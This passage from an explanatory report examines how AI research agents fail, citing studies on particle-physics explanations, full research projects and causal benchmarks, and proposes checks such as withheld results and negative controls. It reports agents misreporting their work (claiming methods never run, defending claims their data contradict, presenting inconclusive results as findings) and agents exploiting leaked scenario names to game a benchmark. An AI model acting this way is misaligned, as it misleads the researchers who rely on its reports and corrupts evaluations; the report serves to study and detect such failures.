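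Three of the five agents that received only this open question defended a false explanation. Each calculated how much of an event's light arrives in the first 20% to 25% of its duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this share was higher for electrons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. Counting the light within one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of the first photon gives the opposite result.

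| Share of light | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first part of the event's duration | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| In the first part of the event's duration | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Within one nanosecond of the first photon | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |

At 10 metres, an electron event contains about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it is more likely to include a very late one. If all the light in an event arrives within 10 nanoseconds except for one photon at 100, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains almost all the photons. Without the late photon, it would last only 2.5 nanoseconds. The agents' measure therefore depended on the number of photons. This shortcut disappeared at 25 metres, where the two particles produce similar numbers of photons.

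When Eulig supplied the better measure and the physics behind it, all five agents in that group applied it correctly. Another five received a false claim about the particles, and all of them rejected it because of their data. Yet after rejecting the false claim, one of these agents defended its own preferred measure with statements that its tables contradicted.

Across all conditions, 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models reached a correct result but gave a wrong explanation for it. All the runs used the same physics problem, and one person classified them. The runs show that this failure occurs, but not how common it is in newer models.

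### Failures over whole research projects

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of runs on AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks from published research in seven fields. The agents saw the open problem but not the published findings. Eight combinations of a model and agent software each attempted every task, from the first idea to a written report, which gave 800 runs.

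The researchers sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Some can be found only by comparing the report with the code and logs, such as when the report describes a method the agent never ran. The researchers therefore labeled the runs with an agent that could open all of these files. Its agreement with human experts was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single model that read only the transcript scored 0.53.

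Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning they do not check their claims against their findings, revise those claims, or question their approach. They attribute this to the models rather than the software around them, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and software. This second conclusion is weak because six combinations used the same software, no model ran with more than one kind of software, and every agent followed the same six stages. The software and the procedure could therefore have contributed to the failures.

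In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) look more closely at the failure to revise. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors firmly rejected both results. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented inconclusive negative results as findings.

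AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems during the six days. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of designing better experiments, and they left more than half of one of their budgets unspent. Some models in *DISCERN* similarly recognised a flaw but did not change their conclusions enough.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, but a run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

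### Why success in mathematics is weak evidence

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and proof-checking software has verified the proofs. The software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a misleading pattern leads a model to an invalid step, the software rejects the proof, and the model can easily make thousands more attempts.

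No program can verify a causal claim from records alone. It can check whether a causal model fits the data, but models A and B from the introduction both fit perfectly, and thousands of further attempts would only produce more models that fit. An experiment can distinguish A from B, but its results are noisy and may come from a biased sample, as with the drones.

Mathematical ability helps with part of the work. Once someone has fixed the causal graph and the assumptions, a known algorithm can determine whether the data identify an effect. Many of the errors that Leban and colleagues observed occurred at this step, so better mathematical reasoning could reduce them. But mathematical reasoning cannot show that the graph is right. The health minister's adjustment for blood pressure is validly derived, but it would give the wrong survival rates if physicians also prescribed by age and age affected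 survival.

### Checks that would catch these errors

Researchers can withhold the results of some interventions and have the system predict them. They should split the data by intervention, not by individual record, because a network can succeed by memorising a gene's effect if cells with that gene altered appear in both the training and the test data. They should also compare the predictions with simple baselines, such as estimating the effect of altering two genes by adding their separate effects.

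Even a small experiment can expose a large causal mistake. Suppose an agent predicts from the hospital records that 74% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug. If a trial gave the drug to 100 randomly chosen patients, about 25 would survive, with a standard error of about four, so the prediction would be off by more than ten standard errors.

Negative controls are cases where researchers know that there is no effect. Researchers can use them even when a trial is impossible. In the drug example, about 74% of treated patients had high blood pressure before treatment, compared with about 3% of untreated patients. The drug cannot have changed a measurement that physicians took before prescribing it. An agent that treats raw differences as effects would conclude that it had, so the agent's estimate of the drug's effect on survival is not trustworthy either. Passing such a control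 is weaker evidence than failing it, because a confounder might affect survival but not the control.

An agent that rejects everything would pass any test made up only of defective data, so tests also need sound data, like the eight sound data sets in *DISCERN*.

Predictions made in advance test an agent's explanation itself. Eulig proposes working out which of two quantities the explanation implies should be larger in a new setting, then running the simulation there. A wrong explanation with an even chance of passing each test would pass all five of five independent tests only about 3% of the time.

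This check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations in the study, though Eulig designed it after seeing them. It did not expose the other three, which came from the open-ended runs. Eulig caught those by calculating the better measure on the same data, which requires already knowing that measure. For a new discovery, researchers would have to test the explanation's intermediate steps, for instance by removing the late photons and checking whether the supposed burst remains.

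Testing on fresh data also reveals designs that only looked good by chance. In *CausalGame*, some designs had survival rates of 75% to 85% in the small trial batches. In the final test with 1,000 drones, their survival rates fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points if the agent's report lacked a correct causal explanation, and rose by an average of 3.0 points if it had one.

A laboratory should store the withheld results where the agent cannot reach them, and record the agent's predictions before anyone runs the experiment. An early version of *CausalGame* accidentally revealed its scenario names, one of which included the words "trap" and "env_shift". Agents used these names to work out what was hidden, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected runs.
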